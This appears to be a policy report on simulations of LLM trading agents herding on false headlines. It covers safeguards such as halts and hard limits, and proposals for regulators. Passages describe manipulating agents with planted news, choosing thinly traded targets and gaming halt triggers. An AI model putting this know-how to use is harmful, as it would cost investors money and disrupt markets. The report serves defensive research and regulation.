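This evidence is weaker than the evidence on headlines. Each probability comes from only nine answers per market situation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold on the headline in all of their answers, so the small sample matters little there, but their decisions based on price alone were less consistent. Wang and Saxena redrew the nine answers at random 30 times to test how much the results varied. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the moderate sale crashed the market in every run under some redraws but in only 40% of runs under others. With 800 Gemini agents, the share ranged from none of the runs to all of them. The DeepSeek effect is probably real in this market, but the Gemini result could be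 an accident of sampling. For the large sale with 400 DeepSeek agents, the range was much narrower, from 15.8% to 18.1%.

Faster models made the price fall further because the agents reacted to each other's sales sooner. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds, the large sale lowered the price by 35.9%.

### Why the agents' timing matters

Wang and Saxena also changed one assumption at a time. The table gives the most informative results with DeepSeek's decisions. (The first row has 93% rather than 92% because most of these checks used 30 runs.)

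| Change to the simulation | Headline crashes with 200 agents | Headline crashes with 400 agents | Fall after the large sale with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 8.6% |
| No thinning of liquidity | 0% | 100% | 13.4% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Agents hold different amounts | 100% | 100% | 18.1% |
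| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Decision cycles from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

Mixing models gave almost no protection against the headline, since all three models usually sold in response to it. Mixing helped more after the large sale because a third of the agents followed Luna, which did not react to the fall in price.

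Wang and Saxena gave the agents different investment styles, telling each model to act for a buy-and-hold saver, a momentum trader, a value investor, a cautious retiree or a day trader. Fewer agents then sold on the headline, but the momentum traders sold when prices fell. As a result, 400 Luna agents, which were harmless without these styles, turned the moderate sale into a crash in every run.

With 400 agents, giving them different decision cycles was the only change that prevented most crashes, because it spread the same sales over a longer time. This matters because real agents don't share a cycle. But with 600 agents, 97% of runs crashed even with different cycles.

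In the formula for smooth selling, the threshold depends strongly on timing. If all orders arrive within 60 seconds, about 86 agents are enough. If each agent instead checks the news once at a random moment in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, it takes about 33,000, and the company would probably deny the story before most of them had read it.

Real schedules may not be random, though. Robinhood's example of Loops, its planned feature for standing instructions, is an agent that checks the market every morning. If thousands of customers schedule that check for the same minute, a false story published overnight could make their agents sell closer together in time than in the simulation.

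### From simulated agents to real accounts

The thresholds apply to a market in which selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by about 2.6%. Wang and Saxena compare this market to a thinly traded stock. To simulate a market k times deeper, they multiplied the value traders' purchases by k and divided the price impact by k. With k at 2, 5 and 10, 300 × k agents crashed the market in at least 96% of runs. But 200 × k agents did so in at most 24%, compared with about 92% for 200 agents in the original market, because orders from a larger group arrive more evenly.

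In the market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash every time. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the more than 150,000 accounts that Robinhood customers had opened for AI agents. The comparison overstates how close the danger is, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 in a single stock, while the average real account holds at most about $1,700, based on 金融界's total of just over $250 million. Together, the 1,500 simulated agents hold $45 million, equal to the entire contents of about 27,000 average real accounts, or 18% of them.

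Small accounts also place small orders, so their combined selling is smooth and the crash threshold rises to the level for smooth selling. In the original thin market, that threshold is about 343 agents with $30,000 each, or $10 million in total. To reach it, Robinhood's agents would need to have 4% of all their money in one thinly traded stock and sell it within the same four minutes.

That is unlikely for most stocks today, but the required sum is smaller in a shallower market. If agents had 1% of their money, $2.5 million, in one small company, selling it could crash a market about a quarter as deep as the simulated one, in which selling $3 million over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.5%. Someone planting a story would look for a small company that is popular with agents' owners. The threshold will become easier to reach if money in these accounts grows faster than the liquidity of the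 stocks they hold.

### Corroboration, halts and hard limits

Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards that an agent's builder or broker could add. With corroboration, an agent acts on a headline only if a second source confirms it. An automatic halt, which works without consulting the language model, freezes all new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within 60 seconds by more than three standard deviations of normal one-minute price changes. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost $900, which is 3% of the value of a full position.

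The model also included Limit Up-Limit Down, the US rule that keeps trades within a price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the band's edge. The table gives the average deepest fall when 400 agents follow DeepSeek's decisions.

| Safeguard | False headline | Moderate sale | Large sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no safeguard | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
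| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Corroboration appears to work perfectly against the headline because Wang and Saxena assumed that no second source would confirm it. The market crashed in 80% to 100% of runs when the check failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, and in 88% of runs when it failed for half of 400 agents. In both cases, about 200 agents treat the story as true, which is enough to cause a crash in the basic simulation too.

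In practice, failures are unlikely to be random. When Reuters repeated CNBC's false tariff headline in April 2025, every agent that accepted Reuters as a second source would have been fooled at once. Wang and Saxena expect that checking only whether an item came from a reputable account would have let through all four hoaxes they replayed, because the hoaxes came from a hacked news agency, accounts with verification badges and a press-release service.

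The first agents to sell push the price down, which triggers the automatic halt before the other agents' orders arrive. The halt doesn't depend on judging the news, so it also works when nobody has published anything false. But it only delays the other agents' decisions, and an agent that reads the same uncorrected story ten minutes later may still sell. The halt therefore protects an agent's owner best if a correction appears in the meantime or the agent uses the time to look for one.

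Hard limits act later than the halt. In the headline runs, many agents sell before any has lost money, and the limits stop the rest only once the price has dropped by about 3%, which is why the average fall was 3.6%. Of these runs, 6% still crashed. The limits work better against the agents' response to the large sale, because by the time these agents would sell into the falling market, they have already lost too much to be allowed to trade.

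With both the halt and the limits in place, no run crashed even when corroboration failed for half of the agents. In all 15 sets of assumptions that Wang and Saxena tried with DeepSeek's decisions, the two safeguards together kept the deepest fall within 1.1 percentage points of the deepest fall without agents. This is the most useful result for someone building a trading agent, because both safeguards use only prices and positions, which a broker already has.

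None of the 15 papers that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to halt trading without calling the model, and none of the seven code releases enforces a position limit or stop-loss outside the model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but both are missing from its code.

### Why stop-losses made crashes worse

Wang and Saxena's hard limit stops the agent from trading, so it keeps its shares, whereas a stop-loss sells them. The two can use the same 3% threshold, but they have opposite effects when many agents use them. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss, 400 of 450 shocks led to a fall of more than 50%.

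Suppose 400 agents all bought near $100. At $97, the first agents hit their stop-losses and sell 300 shares each. Each sale lowers the price by 12 to 60 cents, which triggers other agents' stop-losses, and their sales lower the price further. At $97, the value traders buy only 240 shares a second, fewer than a single agent sells.

The exact size of these collapses means little. If all 400 agents sold in the same second, the price rule would subtract $48 at the starting price impact and $240 at five times that level, enough to push a $100 stock below zero. In a real market, bargain hunters would probably start buying well before the price fell that far, and an exchange might stop trading. But the chain reaction is realistic, and shared loss rules also deepened falls in Kohli's simulation.

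The large sale still led to a collapse in all 150 runs that combined the halt with stop-loss orders, because those orders run separately from the model's decisions and bypassed the halt. A builder who wants to protect customers may well add a stop-loss first, since it is familiar and many agents already suggest a stop-loss price with each trade. It can be sensible for a single investor in a liquid stock, but if thousands of agents use the same one, it can cause the loss it was meant to limit.

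A limit that stops trading also has a drawback, because ordinary price movements can trigger it. For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, a random price path falls 3% below its start within five trading days about half the time. An agent with the tested limit would therefore stop often, and its owner would need a rule for when to restart it. Wang and Saxena simulated only one hour, so their results can't show whether restarting many agents at once causes new problems.

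### False halts and true news

Agents can trigger a halt through their own normal trading. The threshold of three standard deviations is roughly a 0.2% price move in this calm market, so two agents selling within seconds of each other can trigger a halt. In an hour without a shock, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered an average of 0.6 halts and 400 Gemini agents triggered 2.4. Each halt lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents couldn't trade for about 24 minutes of every hour.

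Raising the trigger to five standard deviations reduced false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Combined with hard limits, this looser setting still kept each fall within 1.5 points of the level without agents, so some loosening seems worthwhile. The right setting for a real stock is harder to choose because large jumps are more common in real prices than in the simulated noise, and ordinary news might trigger a halt.

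With both safeguards on, Gemini agents traded 4.1% of their holdings per calm hour instead of 9.8%. The position cap caused this drop because it equalled the agents' starting position, which blocked them from buying more. Raising the cap to 600 shares restored normal trading and changed the deepest falls under the hard limits by at most 0.1 points.

A halt might trap investors when the bad news is true. Wang and Saxena tested this by cutting the stock's true value by 8%. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors were 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

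Selling was a mistake here because the agents sold too much, too late and all together. But the calculation compares selling only with keeping the shares, and it uses a single fixed number for their new value. Real bad news can unfold over days, as when an accounting investigation ends in bankruptcy. A ten-minute delay would matter little then, but an agent that had hit its loss limit would keep the shares as the price kept falling, unless its owner stepped in.

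### Why the exchange's pause didn't start

In the simulation, Limit Up-Limit Down stops the price from moving more than 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Trading didn't pause in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, or in any of 1,500 runs with the replayed hoaxes.

The agents sell over about four minutes, so the average falls with the price. Suppose the price was $100 for three minutes and then $94 for two. The five-minute average is $97.60, and the lower edge of the band is about $92.70. The stock has lost 6% but is still inside the band. A cluster of orders may briefly push the price to the edge, but value traders probably lift it again within 15 seconds.

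After the large sale, trading did pause, twice per run on average. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the pauses reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, still deeper than the 9.2% fall without agents. The rule therefore helps against sudden drops but misses slower ones, even when they are just as deep. Wang and Saxena used the 5% band for large stocks, although their market resembles that of a thinly traded stock. With a wider band, pauses would be even rarer.

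### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated investors cannot intervene. Robinhood's built-in agents wait for the customer's approval by default. Customers would check their phones at different times, spreading sales over hours, and some would refuse to sell. By the smooth-selling formula, either effect raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash. But the 150,000 accounts in Wang and Saxena's comparison belong to customers who connected their own agents, and we don't know how many of those agents ask for permission.

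Professional traders might also buy more aggressively than the simulated value traders, who never buy more than 80 shares a second per dollar. A firm that was sure the story was false could buy 112,000 shares at an average of $95 and make $560,000 when the price recovered. Doubling the number of value traders prevented every headline crash with 200 agents, but not with 400.

However, the simulated value traders know that the stock is worth $100, so no headline makes them hesitate. Real professionals don't know the true value, and may wait to buy until they know whether the SEC really is investigating, just as market makers cancelled their bids after the AP tweet. When Wang and Saxena halved the number of value traders, the large sale lowered the price by 18.4% even without any agents. The simulation could therefore understate how much professionals buy once they know a story is false, and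 overstate how much they buy in the minutes before that.

The assumption that every agent holds the same stock matters most. An agent with a tenth of its money in the company sells a tenth as much, so a crash needs ten times as many such agents. Wang and Saxena also recorded the models' decisions for Microsoft, JPMorgan and ExxonMobil, whose shares are far too liquid for a few hundred agents to crash. A model might be either less or more likely to sell shares in a small company about which it has little information.

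The thresholds are therefore poor forecasts for any particular stock. Comparisons between the safeguards are more reliable, because they depend less on how many agents hold the stock. Wang and Saxena suggest adapting ABIDES, an existing market simulator, to the order book of one real stock, which would give a more realistic count.

### Results from other simulated markets

Agents can cause crashes without false news, but with ordinary commentary, the language-model traders in Ross and colleagues' simulated market moved the price closer to the true value. The results differ because the agents had different information. Ross and colleagues' agents received an approximate signal of the true value and bought when the price fell below it. For every dollar of mispricing, Gemini's orders grew by about 1.5 shares and Claude Sonnet's by about 1.15, and Gemini's market had the smaller pricing error.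 Wang and Saxena's agents received only recent prices, their own position and sometimes a headline, so a falling price gave DeepSeek a reason to sell.

Real agents are somewhere in between. They can read company accounts and analysts' estimates, but nobody gives them the true value. Better information about value might make agents buy during a fall that happens without news. It is less likely to help against a false report about the company, because the report gives them a reason to doubt their earlier estimate. Ross and colleagues' agents had an estimate of value, and false commentary still misled them.

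Prices in Ross and colleagues' market swung more as the share of AI traders grew, even with ordinary commentary. Prices can therefore stay close to the true value on average while making larger short-term moves.

Ross and colleagues' simulation can't confirm the thresholds, because its price rule divides net orders by the number of traders. If every agent sells 300 shares, the price falls equally far in a market of 200 agents and a market of 400. Only the proportion of AI traders in the market matters, not their number. Ross and colleagues also didn't test halts, limits or corroboration.

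Ross and colleagues found another cause of similar trading, unrelated to news. Their agents all started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at similar times, whichever model they used. Wang and Saxena's agents also start with equal positions, but when Wang and Saxena gave them different amounts, the headline still crashed the market in every run, so identical holdings were not the cause there.

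Other simulations that Wang and Saxena cite support parts of the explanation. Fake news lowered prices in a 2024 simulation, and agents with the same prompt made more similar trades in a 2026 stress test. Evidence that false news can make many agents sell together therefore comes from several research groups, but the figures for how many agents it takes to cause a crash, and for how well halts and hard limits work, come only from Wang and Saxena's simulation.

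## Choosing what regulators should monitor and require

A broker can put halts and loss limits on its own customers' agents, but it can't see other brokers' agents. Suppose four brokers each have 100 agents holding the same thinly traded stock. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 400 agents are enough to cause a crash, but 100 are not. Only a regulator could add up the accounts across brokers, but the records that US and European regulators collect today don't show which orders came from customers' AI agents.

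### What authorities can see today

The most complete record of US trading is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders for shares and stock options. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build it in 2012, and they finished in 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a request for public comment on how to improve the system, describes its contents. The CAT tracks each order from the broker that first receives it, through every change, cancellation and transfer to another firm, to the final trade. In 2024 it recorded 154 trillion such events. It doesn't cover futures, such as the e-mini, or direct trading in cryptocurrencies.

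If the CAT had existed in 2013, the SEC could probably have found out whether share sales or cancelled quotes came first after the AP tweet. The CAT is much less useful during a crash, because firms don't have to report an order until the next morning.

The CAT no longer contains customers' names, because the SEC gradually let the exchanges stop collecting names, addresses, birth dates and tax numbers, and made this permanent in January 2026. Regulators can instead generate a code for each customer that links the person's trades at different brokers. To identify the customer, they have to ask a broker, usually through an older system called electronic blue sheets. Blue sheets give the customer's name, address, tax number and employer, but they cover only completed trades, so they can't show the cancelled orders that reveal spoofing.

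Exchanges and brokers pay for the CAT, and its funding has caused years of argument. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first 2025 budget was more than $248 million and the 2026 budget was about $156 million. An appeals court threw out one funding plan in 2025, and the SEC approved a replacement in March 2026. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) sets out a fee on brokers that execute trades, to cover costs from May to December.

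On November 20, 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the plan would save over $100 million a year. Brokers would still report substantially the same information. *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026) reports that several exchanges, the trading firm Citadel and the brokers' main trade association had supported funding by Congress. Such funding would end the dispute over fees, but it would make the main record of US trading depend on a budget that Congress can cut.

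### One false headline in three sets of records

Suppose that at 10:00 a.m. someone posts a false report that the SEC is investigating a small US company. Within four minutes, 400 customers' AI agents sell the company's shares through three US brokers, and a few more sell in Frankfurt through a German broker. The table shows what an investigator could learn from each set of records.

| Question | US audit trail | A broker's own records | EU trade reports |
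|---|---|---|---|
| Who sold? | A code for each customer | Name, address and tax number | An identifier for each customer |
| When? | The time of every step of the order | The time the order arrived and the time it traded | The time of the trade |
| Through whom? | Every broker and exchange that handled the order | The broker's own part and the next firm | The reporting firm and the trading venue |
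| Which model decided? | No | Only if the broker supplied the agent | No |
| What had it read? | No | At most, what the broker sent it | No |
| Did agents at other brokers share the model and the news? | No | No | No |

According to Legis1, the SEC's proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' records could therefore disagree by at most a tenth of a second. Records that accurate can show which agent sold first when the agents take minutes to decide, but not which high-speed firm cancelled its orders first.

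In the EU, an investment firm has to report a code for any algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision or carried out the order. Each firm makes up its own codes, so two firms running the same model would report different ones, and the regulator would have to ask each firm what its code stood for. When a customer's own agent decides to sell, the report treats the sale as the customer's decision, so the code doesn't identify the agent.

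A broker's records can reveal more. Robinhood keeps agents in separate accounts, so it knows which orders came from them. It could also keep records of the data requests an agent made just before selling, and of the posts it sent to customers who subscribe to its social media feed. It has no record of what the agent read elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol, which connects these agents to the broker, lets the connecting program give its name and version. The broker can't easily check these details, and they may not identify the model because one program can use several.

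The investigator could guess that the 400 accounts had something in common, because they all sold within four minutes. But 400 people who had read the same post might also sell that quickly. To settle the question, the investigator would need records from the AI companies, which may have the prompts and the models' answers if they haven't deleted them. The SEC can demand these records in a formal investigation, but it doesn't routinely receive them the way it receives brokers' records.

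### Duties that brokers and advisers already have

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the main US rule on faulty orders, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes because of their price or size. The broker must control these checks itself. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2013, against Knight Capital, whose faulty software had cost the firm about $460 million in 45 minutes.

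Rule 15c3-5 would do little about the 400 agents. Each one sells shares that its customer owns, at the market price and in a normal quantity, so every order would pass the rule's checks. The rule protects the market from a single customer or firm whose orders have gone badly wrong, but here the danger comes from the agents' combined sales.

The EU's equivalent, RTS 6, covers firms that trade by algorithm. As Ren and colleagues note, it requires them to test algorithms before using them, check orders before sending them, and monitor trading as it happens. A firm must also have a kill function that immediately cancels all its unfilled orders. This helps when a program floods an exchange with waiting orders, but it would rarely stop an agent from selling on a false headline, because a market order in a busy stock usually fills within a second, leaving nothing to cancel. The firm would also have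 to block the agent's next order.

Other rules cover investment advice. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker that recommends a trade to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires most paid investment advisers to register and imposes duties of care and loyalty to their clients. Neither rule requires anyone to check whether a news story is true, but an adviser who sold a client's entire holding because of an anonymous post would have trouble defending the decision.

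### When the customer brings the agent

All these duties are designed for cases where a regulated firm wrote the algorithm, bought it or gave the advice. That isn't the case when a customer connects an outside agent. The broker can argue that it recommended nothing and only carried out the customer's order. The AI company can argue that it sells a general tool and isn't in the investment business. The customer has accepted the risk under the broker's terms, but probably doesn't know how the agent makes decisions.

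Eight Democratic members of the House of Representatives raised this problem with the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, in June 2026. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), they asked 13 questions, including when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent. They also asked whether the SEC has required or recommended trade approvals, logs, or limits on funding, positions and order size. They requested written answers by July 31. It is unclear whether the SEC has replied.

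The letter asks about herding and manipulated information in separate questions. The SEC could give reassuring answers to both and still miss the combined danger that one false story makes thousands of agents sell together.

Brokers' disclaimers may protect them less than they appear to. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the act, so a customer can't sign away a duty that the broker has under it. But a disclaimer can also be evidence about whether the broker had a duty at all. If a broker says plainly that it recommends nothing, a court may be more likely to agree that it made no recommendation. The argument that the broker made no recommendation is much weaker for the agents that Robinhood built into its own app, because the company chose the models on offer and sells the news feed.

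If brokers were liable for every bad decision by an outside agent, they would probably ban such agents. Some British financial institutions have already restricted third parties' automated access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Customers might get around a ban by giving an agent their password and letting it use the website as a person would. The broker would then no longer know which orders came from software.

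It seems more sensible to hold each company responsible for what it controls. A broker controls how much an agent can trade, how fast, and whether it can keep selling after a sharp fall in price, no matter who wrote the agent. A company that advertises its model for trading sets the model's instructions and controls its search tools.

### Labelling orders and keeping logs

The simplest new requirement would be a label in the CAT on every order that an AI agent decided to place. If a stock fell suddenly, the SEC could see the next day how much of the selling came from agents, which brokers they used, and whether they sold before or after the price began to drop. Without the label, it would have to ask each broker separately.

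Storing the label would cost almost nothing. At the 2026 budget and the 2024 volume of records, the CAT costs about $1 per million events. Robinhood's agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, mostly to look things up. Even if each use created a CAT record, the resulting 7.6 billion or so records a year would cost roughly $7,600. The main expense is changing the reporting software at every broker that accepts orders from agents. Katten's *The CAT's New Diet* describes a cap under which additions that would materially raise operating costs need a formal amendment or an SEC order. A single label might not raise costs enough to need either.

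The label would miss people who trade by hand on a chatbot's advice and agents that use a broker's website as a person would, so it would show only the minimum amount of AI trading. A regulator that forgot this could mistake growth in unlabelled agents for a fall in the use of agents.

To explain a sale, a reviewer needs more than a label, so someone has to keep a record of what the agent read and which version of the model was running. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a reviewer would need, including the time and source of each input, the contents of the agent's memory and any human approval. In an invented example, an agent reads an altered headline about Nvidia on day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It then buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 more on day 5. A loss leads to a review on day 9.

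The order records in this example show two ordinary purchases. A log of inputs would show that the genuine news feed never carried the headline, and the memory records would show that both purchases were based on the same false belief. A regulator with such logs from many agents could search for every later trade based on one planted story. Some records also need to come from outside the agent. The agent believes it owns 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

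Storage is also affordable here. If agents kept 10 kilobytes of text, well over a thousand words, for each use of Robinhood's tools, they would produce about 75 terabytes in a trading year. Storing that much at two cents a gigabyte per month would cost around $1,500 a month.

Privacy is a better objection. Randall reports that the head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" even after it no longer included names. Agents' logs could contain a customer's debts, health worries and retirement plans. It would be safer to leave the logs with the company that runs the agent and let regulators request those for the relevant hours, as they do with blue sheets. If an agent runs on a customer's own computer, the customer may have the only full log, though a broker could require the customer to keep one as a condition of connecting.

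Logs also let regulators investigate, but they may still not find the cause. In one test of failed runs by teams of agents, covered by Ren and colleagues, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Finding every agent that received a known false headline is easier, because investigators can do most of it with a text search.

### Counting shared holdings and shared models

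To anticipate a crash, a regulator needs to know which stocks many agents hold, because labels and logs would not give it advance warning. The SEC already tracks large traders, meaning anyone who controls trades of at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. These traders register and receive a number, which they give to their brokers.

The large-trader rule applies to one person who controls many trades, but agents' owners act separately. The rule's daily threshold is also too high. The 400 agents in the simulation owned $12 million of shares, so one person who controlled them all could have sold everything without reaching the threshold.

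Brokers could instead report the total that their agent accounts hold in each company, perhaps once a week. The regulator would add up these totals and compare them with the stock's normal daily trading. If agents hold $2.5 million of a company whose shares trade $5 million a day, their holdings equal half a day's trading. If the shares trade $5 billion a day, the same holdings equal 0.05% of a day's trading, which is too little to worry about. The reports wouldn't need customers' names, and brokers already have the figures.

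This report would do more than the others to identify likely targets. The main objection is that someone planting a false story could use the same list of small companies popular with AI agents to choose a target, so the regulator would have to keep it secret. Weekly figures would also miss stocks that had become popular since the last report.

Reports on how many customers use each model are easier to collect but less useful, since a mix of providers did little to reduce market-wide falls in Kohli's simulation. These reports would matter mainly when something goes wrong with one company's model. Regulators should therefore also ask which news feeds the agents use, when they check the market, and what makes them sell automatically. Brokers set or can see some of this, but often only the AI company knows which model ran.

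### Testing many agents with the same false stories

No existing report can show how many different agents would act on the same false story, because real cases of false news are rare. A regulator could find out through a joint test in which several brokers and AI companies run their agents with pretend money in a closed system. The regulator would send all the agents the same mix of true and invented stories at the same moment.

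Such a test could be small. Five agents reading 100 stories ten times each would make 5,000 decisions, half as many as Wang and Saxena collected for one paper. The most useful result would be the share of false stories that made at least four of the five agents sell, compared with the same share for true stories. The comparison is needed because an agent that ignored all news would resist false stories but also fail to react to true ones.

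Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament in an April 2026 letter that the Bank was working with other countries' authorities to study AI agents in trading, and that the tests would focus on herding that could deepen sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal (2026). As part of its work, the Bank runs Project Logos with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The project places AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers, according to Business Quarter.

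Professional portfolio managers are probably less vulnerable to planted news than private customers, since they usually have colleagues and risk limits. A test of how planted news affects trading agents should therefore include the cheap and free models that private customers use, with the brokers' real instructions and search tools. It should also measure how often customers approve a bad sale when the agent asks them.

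Companies would have reasons to resist the test. A poor result could drive customers away, and publishing the stories would teach attackers what works. Companies might also train their agents to pass. The regulator would have to write new stories each time, because models might have memorized the old ones, as Gemini had the AP tweet. A leaked story could cause a false alarm, so the test system would need to be fully cut off from real news feeds.

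### Signed announcements and wider halts

Companies could also sign their announcements digitally, attaching a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and any program can check. An agent could then be programmed to wait before trading on an unsigned press release in a company's name.

Company signatures would have stopped the fake Emulex and Vinci press releases, and a signed statement from the SEC would have exposed the false bitcoin post. Signatures would not have exposed the fake bids for Avon and Fitbit, because a bid comes from the bidder, not the target, and an invented bidder can have a valid signature of its own. Company signatures also can't verify a news agency's report, a rumour about tariffs or a short seller's accusations. A signature shows only who sent a statement, not whether it is true, and someone who steals the key can sign false statements in the owner's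 name.

Digital signatures are an old and cheap technology, but thousands of small companies would have to keep their signing keys secure, and agents would have to check the signatures. The SEC could start with the official filings that companies must already make, and ask news services to pass the signatures on. Company hoaxes are common enough to justify this, even though it would not address most other false news.

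Market-wide halts would have helped in very few past cases. US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The fall after the AP tweet would have triggered a halt set at 1%, but the index closes at least 1% lower on roughly one trading day in ten, so such a rule would regularly stop the market for no good reason. The false tariff report of 2025 sent prices up, and these halts apply only to falls.

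In July 2026 the Bank of England was exploring "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A switch that a person at the regulator had to press would probably come too late to stop a five-minute crash. The simulated results support an automatic halt at each broker, limited to agents' orders in one stock, which would be faster and would leave everyone else free to buy.

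A rule that required agent halts should stagger the restarts. If all brokers used the same trigger and the same ten-minute pause, every agent would start again at the same moment. A fixed, public trigger would also let someone sell just enough of a thinly traded stock to freeze the agents about to buy it, so brokers could vary the trigger slightly from day to day.

### The Bank of England's change of view

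British officials have moved further on this subject than American ones. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reports that the Bank's job was to keep watching. In her April 2026 letter, Breeden rejected Parliament's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

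Breeden went further in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to central bankers in Portugal on June 30. She said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (quoted in Seers, 2026) and thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. Seers describes this as a possible break with years of insisting that existing rules were enough. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* also quotes her telling policymakers to expect "more frequent technology surprises".

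Her doubt about human approval matters for retail brokers because Robinhood's built-in agents depend on such approval by default. Approval can work for someone who trades twice a month, but it is harder to rely on when an agent proposes ten trades a day while its owner is at work.

By November, Hall was warning that AI trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The full committee was more measured that month. According to Business Quarter, it said that important financial functions still make limited use of such agents, and that safeguards should grow as agents gain authority. The committee also noted that trouble could arise even when every agent is working as intended, as agents are when they react to planted news.

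The Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had surveyed financial firms in October. Of the firms that answered the full survey, about 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, so a firm with one small trial counts as much as one whose agents manage billions. The figures also leave out customers who connect their own agents.

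International bodies have so far mostly described the risks and recommended good practice. In a March 2025 report, IOSCO, the organisation of the world's securities regulators, listed dependence on a few outside AI providers among its main concerns. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible use of AI, covering matters such as testing and incident management. This guidance is addressed to financial firms, not to customers who run agents on their own laptops.

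### The case for leaving the rules technology-neutral

Many regulators would rather not write rules specific to AI. Fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses, and a broker must supervise its business whether its staff use a telephone or a language model. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, told its members in June 2024 that its rules are meant to be technology-neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to other tools. A rule written for the keyword programs of 2013 would have been out of date by the time customers began connecting AI agents to Robinhood.

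The small sums involved are another reason to wait. Agents appear to control about 0.06% of the money on Robinhood's platform, and no known crash has begun with them. Early rules could also favour large brokers, which can spread the cost of compliance over millions of customers. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a broader 2023 proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. The House members have asked it to return to the problems that proposal raised.

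But neutral rules work only if they assign the duty to someone. Existing rules assign it to the firm that uses the algorithm or makes the recommendation, and with an outside agent there may be no such firm. Regulators also haven't always kept their rules neutral. In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their general guidance on model risk, and the new version excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel, according to Ren and colleagues. Banks therefore have less guidance on trading agents than on traditional statistical models.

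Waiting to collect data is also riskier than waiting to restrict agents, because a regulator can tighten limits after the first small crash but can't go back and label the orders that caused it. On present evidence, it makes sense to require the label, the totals of agents' holdings and the logs of brokers' own agents now, and to wait before restricting which models people may use.

The label could apply to any order that no person approved and for which software chose the stock, the amount, or whether to buy or sell. This would cover keyword programs, language models and whatever replaces them. A second label could show whether the software belonged to the broker or came from outside. The SEC is already rewriting the audit trail's reporting rule and is taking comments on the proposal until January 25, 2027.
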